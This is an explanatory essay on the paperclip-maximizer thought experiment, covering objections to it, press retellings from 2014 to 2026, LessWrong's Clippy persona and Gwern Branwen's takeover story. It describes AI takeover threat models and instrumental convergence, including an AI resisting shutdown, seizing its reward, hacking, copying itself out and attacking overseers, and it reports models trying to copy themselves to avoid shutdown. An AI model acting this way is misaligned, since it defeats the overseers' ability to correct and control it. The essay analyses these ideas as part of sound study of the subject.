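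Bostrom objects that a minimum standard does not exclude extreme plans. To use illustrative numbers, building one factory might have a 96 per cent chance of success, while seizing the Earth and checking forever might have a 99.99999 per cent chance. Both plans meet the standard, so if the machine happens to think of the extreme one first, it has no reason to look further. Bostrom does not argue that it would think of that plan first, only that nothing guarantees it would choose a plan people would find natural. He allows that there may be better ways to build an agent that settles for good enough.

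One obvious improvement is to make the machine prefer plans that disturb less of the world. In chapter 8 Bostrom makes an exception for a machine whose goal penalises very wide effects, and in chapter 9 he discusses the idea under the name "domesticity". The difficulty is defining an effect. The machine will make bad trade-offs if its measure disagrees with human judgements about which effects are large. Under a measure based on how much matter the machine itself moved, for example, a persuasive message would count as negligible whatever people did after reading it.

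The definition of "impact" might also stop working as the machine learned more. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which turned out not to exist. Bostrom worries that a superintelligence could find similar mistakes in its programmers' concepts, and that the penalty might then no longer work as intended. Even so, he thinks a goal of self-limitation is probably easier to specify than a full set of human values, and he suggests combining it with physical confinement. He is more hopeful about this remedy than about the range or the threshold.

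The philosopher John Danaher discussed the range and the threshold in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and admitted that he didn't know what to make of the replies. To him, Bostrom seemed to treat the risk as significant however far-fetched the possibilities became. Danaher added that Bostrom might be right to do so, because it is hard to tell which outlandish possibilities a very advanced machine would make likely.

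His complaint is strongest against the reply to the 95 per cent threshold, which works only if the machine finds an extreme plan first. It is weaker against the reply to the exact number, because the recounting follows from how the machine makes every decision. Bostrom claims only that it is much easier for people to convince themselves they have found a solution than to find one. That is a good reason to distrust quick fixes, but it doesn't show how often a modest goal would end in disaster.

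### Goals with a narrow scope

The machine with the million paperclips will protect them for as long as it exists, using anything in the universe to do so. Most jobs are narrower. A manager who wants a delivery from one factory by Friday doesn't want anyone to perfect it afterwards. The argument may work only for a goal that covers the whole world and all of the future, in which case the remedy is to give machines smaller goals.

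Readers made this objection soon after the book came out. *Superintelligence 12*, a post from a 2014 reading group on LessWrong, suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve should make building large amounts of infrastructure less worthwhile. In the comments, participants proposed limiting the machine's energy, its computing time and the area it could affect. One wanted to drop paperclip maximizers altogether, arguing that a sensibly designed mind would have many goals and settle for good enough, as people do. A machine with many goals would indeed have less reason to keep recounting its paperclips. Another participant replied that human minds are messy products of natural selection, and that a programmer writing a mind from scratch could still give it a single goal.

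One writer suggested telling the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world, and argued that a machine too limited to understand the second half of this order could not understand the first half either. This is a fair objection to the idea of a brilliant machine that misreads plain English, but Bostrom assumes that the machine fully understands what people meant and pursues the goal it actually has. Paperclips are also much easier to define in code than disturbances, though this matters less for language models, which learn both concepts from text.

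Bostrom had answered one form of the objection in chapter 7. He imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in a small region of space, such as its home planet. It would still have a reason to gather resources from elsewhere, because it could use them to build stronger defences around the region and computers that worked out better ways of arranging it. Expansion would take few resources to start, since a single self-copying probe could begin colonising a large part of the universe. Even small and shrinking benefits could then justify continued expansion.

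This is a good reply to a limit on space. A goal that concerns only one warehouse specifies where the result must be, but the machine can still look for means anywhere. However, the reply depends on the goal lasting over time, because the machine goes on building defences on the grounds that its goal will still apply to the region tomorrow.

The proposal to add a deadline is therefore harder to rebut. Suppose the machine's goal is to have a million paperclips in the warehouse at six o'clock this evening, and nothing that happens later counts toward it. After six, a recount can no longer turn failure into success, so it has no value under that goal.

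Gallow's milk-delivering machine has to be as quick as possible, but it has no deadline. After the delivery, it may be uncertain whether the milk arrived. If late milk is still better than none, the machine has a reason to keep checking.

A deadline would not remove every danger. A very powerful machine could do great harm before the deadline, and afterwards it would have no reason to switch off any equipment it had left running. A factory owner also wants paperclips next year. If the goal covers every future delivery, the machine again has reason to protect itself and its supplies.

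Bostrom comes closest to discussing a deadline in chapter 10, which covers machines that only answer questions. He suggests giving such a machine a fixed stock of information, a fixed number of computing steps and the goal of answering one question and then shutting down. People would reset it to ask another question. He thinks this might be easier to make safe than a machine that acts freely in the world with a complicated goal, though he repeats his warning about definitions. So although he shows in the paperclip passage that a limit on quantity is not enough, he does not reject narrow goals in general.

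Two examples in chapter 9 suggest that a modest goal could help. In one, the machine values secret numbers that its owners hand over at a steady rate while it cooperates. The first number provides 99 per cent of all the value the machine could ever obtain, and the second provides 99 per cent of the remainder. The machine would cooperate as long as rebelling carried at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next number and cooperating carried a risk below 1 per cent. That difference of more than one percentage point would far outweigh the gains from recounting paperclips. Bostrom worries that the machine might trust its own ability to steal the numbers more than its owners' promise to deliver them.

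The other example compares a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible with one whose goal is to have just forty-five virtual ones. Each suspects that it may be in a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilisation. The first machine largely ignores this possibility because it could make far more paperclips in a real universe than in a simulated one. The second could get its forty-five in either, so it has to consider which behaviour the simulators would reward. If it thinks they would reward cooperation, it may leave humanity alone even when it has the power to take over. Bostrom calls such considerations esoteric, and they would restrain only a machine that took the possibility of a simulation seriously and guessed that the simulators favoured cooperation.

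## How newspapers and magazines retold the scenario, 2014 to 2026

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014, and reporters were retelling the paperclip story by August. That month Kathleen Miles interviewed him for the American news site HuffPost, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. In September Angela Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014), written for The Chronicle of Higher Education, opened with a superintelligence "that just wants more paper clips". A Cambridge research centre on extinction risks reposted the article.

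In a 2015 report that the NZ Herald reprinted, Joel Achenbach quoted a lecture Bostrom gave in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Raffi Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015) profiled Bostrom in The New Yorker that November. In June 2016 The Economist published an article with paperclips in its headline, which is also available from Innovation Toronto as *Frankenstein’s paperclips*.

The popular science site IFLScience retold the paperclip maximizer story in April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the time, some people in the industry wanted to pause AI research.

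The largest cluster of retellings came in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Newspapers had to explain how that could happen. Sam Schechner wrote a question-and-answer guide for The Wall Street Journal, which Hindustan Times also ran as *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. On 16 September the Italian daily Il Foglio published an analysis that appeared in English as *Why we won’t die buried under a mountain of AI-generated paper clips*. Mark O'Connell, an author who had met Bostrom's circle a decade earlier, wrote about the scenario in The Irish Times on 19 September. On 23 September Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan of the Associated Press included it in a list of doomsday scenarios, which ABC News ran as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity* and the Los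 Angeles Times ran as *How AI could put humanity at risk*.

The table compares these ten versions on four points: where the machine gets its goal, whether the writer explains that a clever machine need not share human values, why the machine harms people, and whether the paperclips stand for other goals.

| Retelling | Source of the goal | Intelligence kept separate from values? | Reason for harming people | Other goals equally dangerous? |
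|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles, 2014 | Not stated | Partly: the machine ignores human welfare | Off switch and atoms | Yes |
| Chen, 2014 | Programmers | Yes, but described as a lack of common sense | None | Implied |
| Bostrom in Santa Fe (NZ Herald), 2015 | Not stated | No | None | No |
| Khatchadourian, 2015 | Not stated (the goal is to win a game) | Yes | Off switch and resources | Yes |
| The Economist (Innovation Toronto), 2016 | The machine "decides" | Yes | None, though it resists diversion | Yes |
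| IFLScience, 2023 | Somebody gives it the goal | Partly: it ignores human welfare | Off switch and atoms | Yes |
| Schechner (Hindustan Times), 2026 | Somebody gives an order | No | People are matter | Implied |
| Il Foglio, 2026 | A human user | No | People are not useful to production | Implied |
| O'Connell (The Irish Times), 2026 | A stationery company | Partly: its aims leave out human welfare | People are matter | Yes |
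| AP (Los Angeles Times), 2026 | Somebody gives an order | Partly: AI is neither good nor evil | People might get in the way | Yes, but confused with a false utopia |

These ten articles were hand-picked because they were prominent or easy to find, and some of the table's entries are matters of judgement. Four appeared within about two weeks after the same resignation, so they are hardly independent. None dates from between 2016 and 2023, so the set omits the press coverage of the 2017 browser game *Universal Paperclips*. The table shows forms the story has taken in the press, but not how common each was or what readers understood.

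### Who gives the machine its goal

In all five versions from 2023 onwards, a person gives the machine its task, whereas nobody gives it an order in the five earlier ones. Chen blames "bad programming", The Economist's machine chooses paperclips for itself, and the other three do not explain where the goal came from.

The version with a careless order instead of a design error was already circulating in 2014, so reporters did not gradually replace one with the other. In Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), published the same month as the HuffPost interview, somebody gives the machine an explicit goal, and the writer warns readers to be careful what they wish for. Bostrom has also told the story this way. In Vice's undated interview *Simulated universe thinker Nick Bostrom hasn't stopped believing*, he imagines that "we ask it to make as many paper clips as possible", perhaps because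 we built it to run our paperclip factory. A reporter could therefore have learned of the factory detail, which Yudkowsky complains about, from Bostrom.

O'Connell is the only one of the ten writers whose machine works for a company. A 2023 IFLScience article comes close, through what seems to be a misreading. It credits Bostrom with foreseeing in 2003 that an AI might serve a narrow group, such as "a paperclip manufacturer", and then quotes the passage from his paper. In that passage, the paperclips result from the programmers' design mistake, not from building the machine to serve a narrow group.

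In the Los Angeles Times, Ortutay and Chan also change Bostrom's thought experiment. They write that the AI "was told" to produce as many paperclips as possible, although in the 2003 paper they go on to quote, nobody gives the AI instructions. They use the example to illustrate misalignment, which they define as AI models acting without human authorisation, coordinating with other models or evading oversight. But an AI told to make paperclips has permission to pursue that goal, so the example fits their definition only if the reader notices that nobody authorised the means.

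Readers who are told that someone gave the AI its order may conclude that the solution is to word orders more carefully. Careful wording would not prevent inner misalignment, in which an AI learns a different goal from the one it was trained on, and none of the ten versions describes this problem.

The Economist's machine does have a goal that no human requested, but saying that it "decides" to amass paperclips will make readers wonder why something so clever would make such a stupid decision. *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*, a psychologist's opinion piece published by Common Dreams in autumn 2026, has the same problem, since its machine "alights on" the objective. The psychologist takes the idea from Andrew Leigh, who argues that a machine left to devise its own objective is unlikely to come up with one that suits people. In Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's accounts, the machine gets its final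 goal from design or training and makes its choices accordingly, rather than choosing the goal itself.

One technical retelling is much clearer about where the goal comes from. Andrew Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, a newsletter from the same autumn, quotes a blogger who treats the paperclip maximizer as a reinforcement learning system, meaning a program that learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The score reflects what the creator asked for, because it depends on the number of paperclips. But it says nothing about how to make them, so the machine works out its own methods, and some of these are unwelcome. This is outer misalignment in a precise form, and it puts the mistake in what the score leaves out. (The blogger doubts that such systems can learn to act in anything as large and varied as the real world.)

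### What happens to the off switch

Miles asked Bostrom to explain why a superintelligence would be dangerous. He replied that a paperclip-making machine would soon realise it was better off without humans, because they might switch it off and there would then be fewer paperclips. He added that human bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips.

The second of those sentences contains most of the explanation, and without it the machine seems to fear death as an animal does.

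Schechner retells the whole scenario in one 30-word sentence, whereas Bostrom used 35 words for the off switch alone. In this version, somebody tells a superintelligent machine to maximise paperclip production, and in time it could decide to turn all matter on Earth, including people, into paperclips. Readers learn the goal and the outcome, but not why nobody stops the machine.

Earlier in the Hindustan Times version, Schechner reports a laboratory finding that AI models have taken steps to avoid being shut down, such as trying to copy themselves to another server. He also writes that misaligned models might see killing people as a necessary step towards their goals. The article therefore contains most of the parts of Bostrom's argument, but readers have to connect them. A reader who doesn't could take the laboratory result as a sign of a survival instinct and the paperclips as a separate,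 sillier worry.

Ortutay and Chan do better in about the same space. They write that the danger would arise without ill will, "simply because humans might get in the way" of the model's goal. They do not explain how people would get in the way, but readers can see that the machine's goal gives it a reason to remove people.

The Economist says that the machine resists "any attempt to divert it from this goal", which is close to Bostrom's 2003 sentence about motives, but doesn't explain why. Chen doesn't mention resistance. Her machine collects paperclips, realises that it could get more if it were smarter, and improves itself. Eventually it buys and steals paperclips and perhaps turns the Earth into a factory. Chen correctly explains that the machine wants to improve itself only to get more paperclips. Ortutay and Chan leave self-improvement out of the paperclip story, as does Schechner, although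 Multicore and colleagues regard the growth in intelligence as the story's most important part.

In Il Foglio's version, the machine might eliminate anything "not useful to the goal of production", including humans. Bostrom gives nearly the opposite reason. His machine kills people because they are a threat and because their bodies are useful. It would have no reason to clear away harmless, useless things, since it could put that effort into making paperclips. Il Foglio calls the difficulty the "intermediate goals problem", evidently meaning instrumental goals, but its explanation does not describe one.

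In a psychologist's retelling in Common Dreams, the machine consumes all the metal on the planet. Ordinary paperclips are made of metal, but this version removes the most direct threat to people, that the machine would use their bodies as raw material, because human bodies contain very little metal.

Bostrom's reason appears in full mainly where he gives it himself. Salon and Vice both quote him explaining the off switch and the atoms in almost the same words he used to Miles, and the 2023 article quotes her interview directly. But in Santa Fe he left the reason out, describing a superintelligence whose only goal is paperclips and a "bubble of paper clips spreading through the universe" without explaining how one leads to the other.

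Later in the same NZ Herald article, Achenbach writes that people still control this technology and that "We can unplug it." That was true of the AI systems of 2015, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, because a machine that understood its situation would expect people to try, which the bubble remark doesn't mention.

### Whether the paperclips stand for anything else

Bostrom told Miles that the analogy extends to any AI, not just one that makes paperclips, and that "its actions would pay no heed to human welfare". Salon makes the same point in fewer words: "It doesn't have to be paper clips. It could be anything." Reporters can easily include a sentence like this to answer readers who think the danger is specific to paperclips.

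Miles got further with an interview than she could have with a summary, because she raised objections that a reader might have. She asked whether people could program the machine to make no more than 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom replied with a short version of the argument about a million paperclips, in which the machine ends up building a counting device perhaps the size of a planet. He did not address the ten-day deadline, which is harder to answer than the limit on quantity.

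Miles then suggested making human happiness the machine's main goal. Bostrom answered that if happiness meant pleasure, the machine might put electrodes into everyone's brain, or discard the body and bathe the brain in a drug. Readers of the interview therefore see a silly goal, a limited one and a kind one all go wrong, which supports the general lesson much better than the paperclip example alone.

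In a similar example from Achenbach, engineers program machines never to harm humans, and the machines decide that the best way to obey is to prevent any humans from being born. This example also doesn't involve paperclips, but its danger comes from a badly specified rule rather than from steps that would serve different goals.

The claim that intelligence can serve any goal is harder to get across. The Economist explains it well, saying the "apparently silly scenario" makes the serious point that AIs need not have human-like motives. Chen reports Bostrom's complaint that people picture a superintelligence as a particularly clever maths nerd, when the danger comes from a wholly nonhuman agent. But she adds that this agent lacks common sense, which readers could take to mean that it doesn't realise people would object. Bostrom's machine could predict their objections but would give them no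 weight.

Ortutay and Chan draw the wrong general lesson from the paperclips. They say the example illustrates how a superintelligence could advance a goal that people see as desirable but that turns out to be a "false utopia", but Bostrom's 2003 paper treats that as a separate and subtler failure. The mix-up makes the example harder to believe, because it implies that the machine's makers might have wanted a planet of paperclip factories, which nobody would mistake for a utopia.

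Khatchadourian explains both claims without using paperclips. In people, he writes, intelligence is inseparable from emotional and social awareness, but an AI need not have either. A superintelligence with a goal as harmless as winning a game might gather resources, invent technology and prevent anyone from turning it off, with no more regard for human life than people have for ants. He introduces this with Eurisko, a 1981 program that taught itself a naval war game. It won a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. Its opponents had the rules changed, but it won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. A real program with a silly but effective strategy may persuade some readers more than an imaginary one would, though Eurisko never did anything outside its game.

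Drew Clark's autumn 2026 column, *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, explains instrumental convergence by name and lists four of Bostrom's five instrumental goals, omitting better technology. The term came up when Clark asked ChatGPT how much he should worry about AI taking over the world, and he had also taken an online seminar on the subject. His explanation takes several sentences, where the paperclip example is supposed to take one, but it doesn't depend on a machine with a ridiculous goal.

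### A story without a villain

The paperclip story is short enough to fit in a list. Ortutay and Chan include it alongside nuclear war, engineered diseases and an AI takeover of the internet, giving each a few paragraphs. It is also one of the few specific scenarios available. They report that Coxon wanted to get better at explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, and that he found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Bostrom had published one 23 years earlier, in a paper on his website that reporters could quote.

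Reporters also like the example because nobody in it is evil, which lets them quickly separate the concern from the *Terminator* films that readers already have in mind. Chen opens by saying that the world may not end with "an evil robot overlord". Schechner explains that people who fear AI are not usually worried about robots actively trying to exterminate humanity, as in those films. *Il Foglio* sorts catastrophic risks into three groups: a malevolent AI "in the style of The Terminator", criminals and terrorists who use AI, and people who cause disaster by accident. The paperclip machine belongs to the third group.

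Headlines use the same contrast. According to the summary of IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026), published on 12 September 2026, an AI needn't be evil to destroy us all, and some "might just want to make office equipment". Later that day, Dimitrios Amprazis (2026) told readers of a Greek technology site, in *Μια υπερ-έξυπνη AI που θέλει απλώς να φτιάχνει συνδετήρες θα μπορούσε να*, that a super-smart AI that simply wants to make paperclips could destroy us. The English version of the Italian article, a machine translation, has paperclips in its headline but a "staple maximiser" in its text, which doesn't weaken the argument.

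Press accounts still draw on science fiction. In the paragraph before his paperclip sentence, Schechner mentions a scenario in which "a malevolent AI system" spreads a secret bioweapon, although he has just told readers that malevolence is not the usual worry. The Vice interviewer introduces Bostrom's careful explanation by describing human batteries powering robots that make paperclips, which sounds like *The Matrix*. ABC News illustrated the AP story with a photograph of a worker walking past robots at a trade fair in Beijing.

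The paperclip story also doesn't show that Bostrom wanted superintelligence to be built, although he first used it in a paper that argued for building superintelligence carefully and soon. In the interview after his Santa Fe lecture, he regretted not having made his support clearer in his book, and he thought it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever built superintelligence. Achenbach remarks that most readers had missed this.

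### O'Connell's second look, and October 2026

Unusually among these writers, O'Connell judged the scenario twice, about a decade apart. He spent months in San Francisco, London and Oxford listening to people who expected AI to wipe out humanity, and wrote about them in *To Be a Machine* (2017). He recalls in The Irish Times that AI was still largely an abstract notion then. He did not believe the paperclip story but found it fascinating as an example of how Silicon Valley's rationalism, taken to extremes, could amount to "a kind of madness".

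By September 2026 he accepted that AI had become far more powerful and that its doomsayers were no longer on the fringe. He also thought some of the dangers were real, and mentioned recent attempts to use Anthropic's chatbot Claude to produce biological weapons. But he found the extinction story no more believable than he had ten years earlier. He argued that talk of apocalypse helps AI companies raise money, because a product that could wipe out humanity in the wrong hands sounds as though it could also make investors very rich.

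This is a reason to distrust companies when they advertise their own danger. It is a weaker objection to the paperclip scenario, which Bostrom published twelve years before OpenAI existed. O'Connell summarises the scenario fairly, calling it "deliberately absurd" and explaining that it was meant to show how even a trivial instruction could end in disaster. But he doesn't say which step he rejects. He finds only a "poetic truth" in it, as a metaphor for companies that treat human lives as raw material for profit.

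O'Connell makes one good joke with the scenario. Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars from a legal settlement with authors whose books it used to train its models, and he imagines an AI annihilating all life on Earth to avoid paying. The joke conveys more of Bostrom's reasoning than O'Connell's own summary does, because it shows a small goal leading to catastrophic means without any malice toward authors. In the summary, the machine harms people only by using them as material.

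On 7 October, the essayist Erik J. Larson asked in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) what thought experiments like the paperclip maximizer can teach. He compares them with older ones, such as the philosopher Leibniz's thinking machine, which visitors could enter like a mill and find only parts pushing against other parts. The essay's summary suggests that the paperclip maximizer reveals less about AI than about "our own intuitions and fears". Bostrom used the paperclips to illustrate claims he argued for separately, not as evidence about AI, which weakens this criticism. Few of the newspaper versions include those arguments.

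## Clippy and other paperclip jokes

The people most worried about AI were joking about paperclips several years before newspapers took up the story in 2014. Clippy was Microsoft's animated paperclip, a character with eyes who popped up in older versions of Office to offer help, often unwanted. Members of LessWrong borrowed the name for the paperclip maximizer, and some called any such machine "a clippy". It is unclear who did so first.

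Clippy and the paperclip maximizer have little in common except the paperclip. Clippy, the Office assistant, was weak and annoyed people because it misjudged what they wanted, whereas the maximizer is powerful and can know exactly what people want without caring. Anyone who pictures Clippy will probably imagine software that misunderstands its orders, which is the version of the story Yudkowsky complains about.

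### An alien mind with a user account

By early 2011 somebody was posting on LessWrong in character as Clippy. LessWrong's old encyclopedia describes the character as a maximizer that is trying to talk to humans and is "non-FOOMed", meaning it has not yet made itself vastly more intelligent. Clippy therefore needed people, and it praised "good humans" who bought paperclips. According to its profile page, it once edited the site's entry on paperclip maximizers.

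In many of its jokes, Clippy reasons from a strange goal. One member asked what stopped it from murdering somebody it disliked. In a comment preserved in *All of Clippy's Comments + Replies*, it replied that the victim might still have some potential for improving paperclip production. The answer is funny because Clippy reaches an acceptable conclusion for a reason that wouldn't reassure anyone.

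The account's longest joke about living with people is *Help me transition to human society*, a post in which Clippy looks for a job and a home for its humanoid robot. The robot could pass for a stocky man of 24 to 35 and has no built-in metal parts. When a member worried about her saucepans, Clippy offered a deposit equal to the replacement cost of every metal object at risk. It added that taking them for a few extra paperclips would be wasteful, since it would offend the few people willing to house it. This argument is sound for a weak maximizer, but only while it depends on the people who house it. Bostrom made a similar argument about a machine that calculates pi.

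Another member asked why anyone should help with a project that seemed to end with the Earth turned into paperclips. "Symmetry," Clippy answered, explaining that if people refuse to help beings whose values differ from theirs, beings with other values will refuse to help people for the same reason. The argument has some force between parties who reason alike and need each other, but much less if one of them will soon be able to take what it wants, because its choice then no longer depends on what the other does.

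Clippy started a discussion about making money with Bitcoin, which appealed to it because it could receive payments without a bank asking for its social security number. Wei Dai, who had proposed a forerunner of Bitcoin in 1998, asked how people could know that Clippy wouldn't turn them all into paperclips once it had enough power. Clippy replied that helping it served the values people would hold after significant reflection. When somebody else pressed the point, it suggested that only a racist would expect that. Bitcoin Archive's *Wei Dai clarifies his connection to Bitcoin and begins mining* (2011) dates the exchange to 25 February 2011.

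Neither reply gives any reason to trust Clippy, and the second shows how an alien mind might use a human norm without sharing it. People dislike being called bigots, so the accusation is useful to a machine that wants their help. Clippy's charm could work the same way. When one member called its behaviour adorable, Clippy showed interest in the compliment, and another member took this as a sign that it would try to seem adorable in future.

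One forum member, Kevin, made a deal with Clippy. He promised to make 10²⁰ kilograms of paperclips, roughly 1/60,000 of the Earth's mass, in about 50 years, and Clippy promised to pay $50,000 to him or a charity of his choice within two years. Members reported that Clippy had paid $1,000 to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, though others suspected a publicity stunt. Kevin defended the deal on the grounds that humanity would probably be far more powerful than Clippy by the time the paperclips were due. This reverses the paperclip story, in which the machine is the stronger party.

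Clippy also offered to enforce human promises. It argued that people waste effort trying to prove they are trustworthy, since cheats can fake the same signals, and that they needed an enforcer nobody could sway or stop. A paperclip maximizer would be ideal, it said, because it has no interest in human status. The joke depends on knowing that the thought experiment warns about a machine nobody can stop.

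Not everyone on LessWrong enjoyed the Clippy account. When one member was surprised to find a troll on the site, another replied that "we support his trolling" and cited the more than 2,000 points Clippy had received from other users. Someone else replied that points mostly reward time spent on the site, and put the character firmly in the "obnoxious" category. Another complaint was that Clippy seemed too human, and that Yudkowsky would have written a stranger one. This was a fair criticism of the account as a teaching tool, because a polite character with an odd hobby is easy to like, and readers may forget that its politeness is only a means to more paperclips.

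### A story in which nobody orders paperclips

The title of Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) parodies Clippy's offers of help. Branwen, a writer and independent researcher, set out to imagine a sudden AI takeover that relied only on techniques researchers already knew about.

A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a routine experiment and goes to a bar. His system, HQU, learns to earn reward on a huge variety of tasks, including predicting the next words of web pages. During the night it develops a concept of itself as an agent that people are training. It then comes across an old page about an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to pursue some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. The page is written as a dialogue with an evil AI named Clippy. MoogleBook's censors had removed politically sensitive material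 from the training data, but they had not filtered for the word "paperclip".

To predict what Clippy will say next, HQU has to model how Clippy thinks. It notices that Clippy's situation matches its own, and assigns a probability of about 0.001 per cent to being Clippy. Later, while reading a review of a game about paperclips, it imagines how Clippy's story would end. Clippy would seize the computers that set its reward, raise the reward enormously, and take over the world so that nobody could ever interrupt it.

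Even a tiny probability that it is Clippy is enough to change HQU's behaviour. Suppose, with numbers that are not from the story, that ordinary work earns HQU one unit of reward and a takeover would earn a billion. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, acting like Clippy has an expected value of 10,000 units. HQU therefore begins to act more like Clippy, for example by learning to hack. It then treats these choices as evidence that it is Clippy, which raises the probability and shifts its behaviour further. Eventually it asks itself "What Would Clippy Do?", breaks into a badly written website and copies itself out.

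One reader proposed calling this "Clippy's Wager", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet. It has the same weakness as Pascal's argument, because HQU could imagine an equally unlikely future in which some overseer gives a vast reward for good behaviour, and the two possibilities would cancel out. In the story, HQU has read about Clippy but apparently not about any such overseer, so its decision depends on which stories people happened to put on the internet.

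Nobody in Branwen's story asks for paperclips, and the AI never makes any. MoogleBook wanted a system that was good at many tasks, but got one that cares only about reward, knows that people would call this cheating, and is indifferent. The story fits inner misalignment much better than the tale of the factory owner does. It resembles both Yudkowsky's account of a goal growing out of a reward counter and Bostrom's machine that devotes the universe to guarding its reward signal. Clippy on the forum, by contrast, argued that a real paperclip maximizer would never tamper with its own sensors, because a false reading produces no paperclips.

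The later events largely demonstrate instrumental convergence. The AI steals cryptocurrency, rents computers, spreads through about a billion devices and attacks the people who might stop it, all to secure its reward. After humanity has lost, it turns its attention to the stars because it can't be completely certain that space is empty.

Branwen gives HQU a good deal of luck. The researcher is asleep when its abilities jump, its training includes access to the live internet, and a single software bug gives it access to most of the devices it needs. The story describes a coherent way a takeover might happen but doesn't show that one is likely. It was popular on LessWrong, with 418 points in the site's list of posts about squiggle maximizers, compared with six for a 2017 post about a "Paperclipperer" Halloween costume.

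### A delivery to OpenAI

Paperclips were also a joke between AI companies. An employee of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, sent thousands of paperclips in the shape of OpenAI's spiral logo to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. The Wall Street Journal reported the prank in November 2023, during the upheaval over OpenAI's leadership (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023, *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*). The delivery probably took place in 2022, since another news report dated it to "last year".

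Harikrishnan (2023) repeated the story in *Rival Prank* two days after the Journal's article. The headline credits Anthropic, but the text attributes the delivery to one staff member and does not indicate that the company approved. Harikrishnan interprets the paperclips as a subtle criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety and a hint at danger to humanity.

The prank needed no explanation at OpenAI, where the staff could be expected to know what a paperclip meant. But a recipient could get the joke without following the argument, just by knowing that paperclips stand for a laboratory that destroys the world. The joke is the same whether the machine got its goal from a foolish order or from training that went wrong, though OpenAI would have to address those two problems very differently.

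### What a joke requires of its audience

According to Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, LessWrong's encyclopedia gained an entry on the paperclip maximizer in April 2009, and somebody posted the entry to a programming forum on Reddit in October 2010, where it drew about 450 comments. That was almost four years before Bostrom's book, so the idea already had an audience outside LessWrong. Know Your Meme is less reliable on the idea's origin, because it follows a sentence about Bostrom's 2003 paper with his explanation of the off switch and the atoms, which he gave to HuffPost in 2014.

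In January 2015 a member of a Reddit forum for fiction about clever characters posted a challenge: "You are a paperclip maximizer who has been let out of the box." Players had to say how they would destroy the world. Anyone who tries has to work out what such a machine would need, and will soon think of hiding, money and copies of itself. A player can discover instrumental convergence this way without having heard of it. The challenge teaches little about the orthogonality thesis, because players are given a goal and aren't asked to examine it.

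Other jokes require less background. A Halloween costume relies only on the idea of a machine obsessed with stationery, as do many jokes that use the Office assistant's face. The face suits a Facebook page called Clippius Maximus, where the maximizer comments on current events. One internet commenter imagined Clippy appearing on television to announce that drones were about to vaporise the human species, and offering to help if people begged. The joke works because people were rude about the assistant and it might bear a grudge, a motive that Bostrom deliberately left out of his thought experiment.

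### The other Clippy returns

The Office assistant took on a new meaning unrelated to the end of the world in August 2025. On 7 August, Louis Rossmann, a YouTuber who campaigns for consumer rights, posted a video asking viewers to change their profile pictures to Clippy. Within days the picture was all over social media, according to Know Your Meme's *Why Is Everyone Making 'Clippy' Their Profile Picture?* (2025). Hamilton (2025), in *Clippy PFP Movement / Change Your Profile Picture to Clippy*, describes the campaign as a stand against unethical conduct by technology companies, such as selling personal data. The Daily Dot says it also opposes forced subscriptions, limits on people's right to repair what they own, and "AI overreach".

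Rossmann chose Clippy because it was annoying but harmless. In the video he says it "just wanted to help" and would still work if somebody turned it on today, unlike software that depends on a company's servers. He wanted technology executives to log in to their office chat and see thousands of Clippys.

Rossmann's campaign uses the same picture as the older joke. Outside the circles that read LessWrong, the campaign's meaning is probably the better known, because many more people remember Office than have heard of a paperclip maximizer. A picture of Clippy beside a comment about AI could now express either fear of extinction or resentment of subscriptions. The arguments overlap less, since the campaign is not about superintelligence, but they differ on motives. Rossmann contrasts a well-meaning program with companies that act in bad faith, so his followers learn to look for bad intentions,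 which would not reveal the danger from a paperclip maximizer.

### Whether the jokes helped

The best evidence that humour kept people discussing the idea comes from the years between Bostrom's paper and his book, when few newspapers were interested. The Clippy account gave LessWrong members a reason to keep returning to the subject, and some of their discussion was serious. A commenter in *Less Wrong used to like Bitcoin before it was cool* credited Clippy with noticing that the currency might let software earn money and hire people, and asked whether this was a problem. Eleven years after Clippy's post, the AI in Branwen's story paid for its computers with stolen cryptocurrency.

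The idea reached the press through Bostrom's book and interviews rather than through jokes, and the reporters who retold it in 2014 and 2015 quoted him, not Clippy. The Clippy account stopped posting in about 2013, before most of that coverage appeared.

Insiders' reactions are part of the case that humour made the concern look eccentric. Even Dai, a respected member of the forum, wasn't sure what the Clippy act was supposed to be, and an outsider would have had to learn about decision theory and "FOOM" to find it funny. The public learned of the OpenAI prank from an article with the phrase "fervent belief" in its headline, which invites readers to see the paperclips as a sect's emblem. But O'Connell had called the thinking behind the scenario a kind of madness without being influenced by Clippy. A sceptic can find the idea absurd even in Bostrom's serious account, so the jokes can be only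 partly responsible for the concern's eccentric image.

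## Universal Paperclips, the 2017 browser game

*Universal Paperclips* is a free browser game in which the player is the paperclip maximizer. Frank Lantz, a game designer who directed the Game Center at New York University, announced it on 9 October 2017. He had planned it as a weekend exercise to teach himself JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, but it took him nine months. His wife Hilary Lantz, a software designer, worked out the equations for the game's growth, and game designer Bennett Foddy made the display for its space battles.

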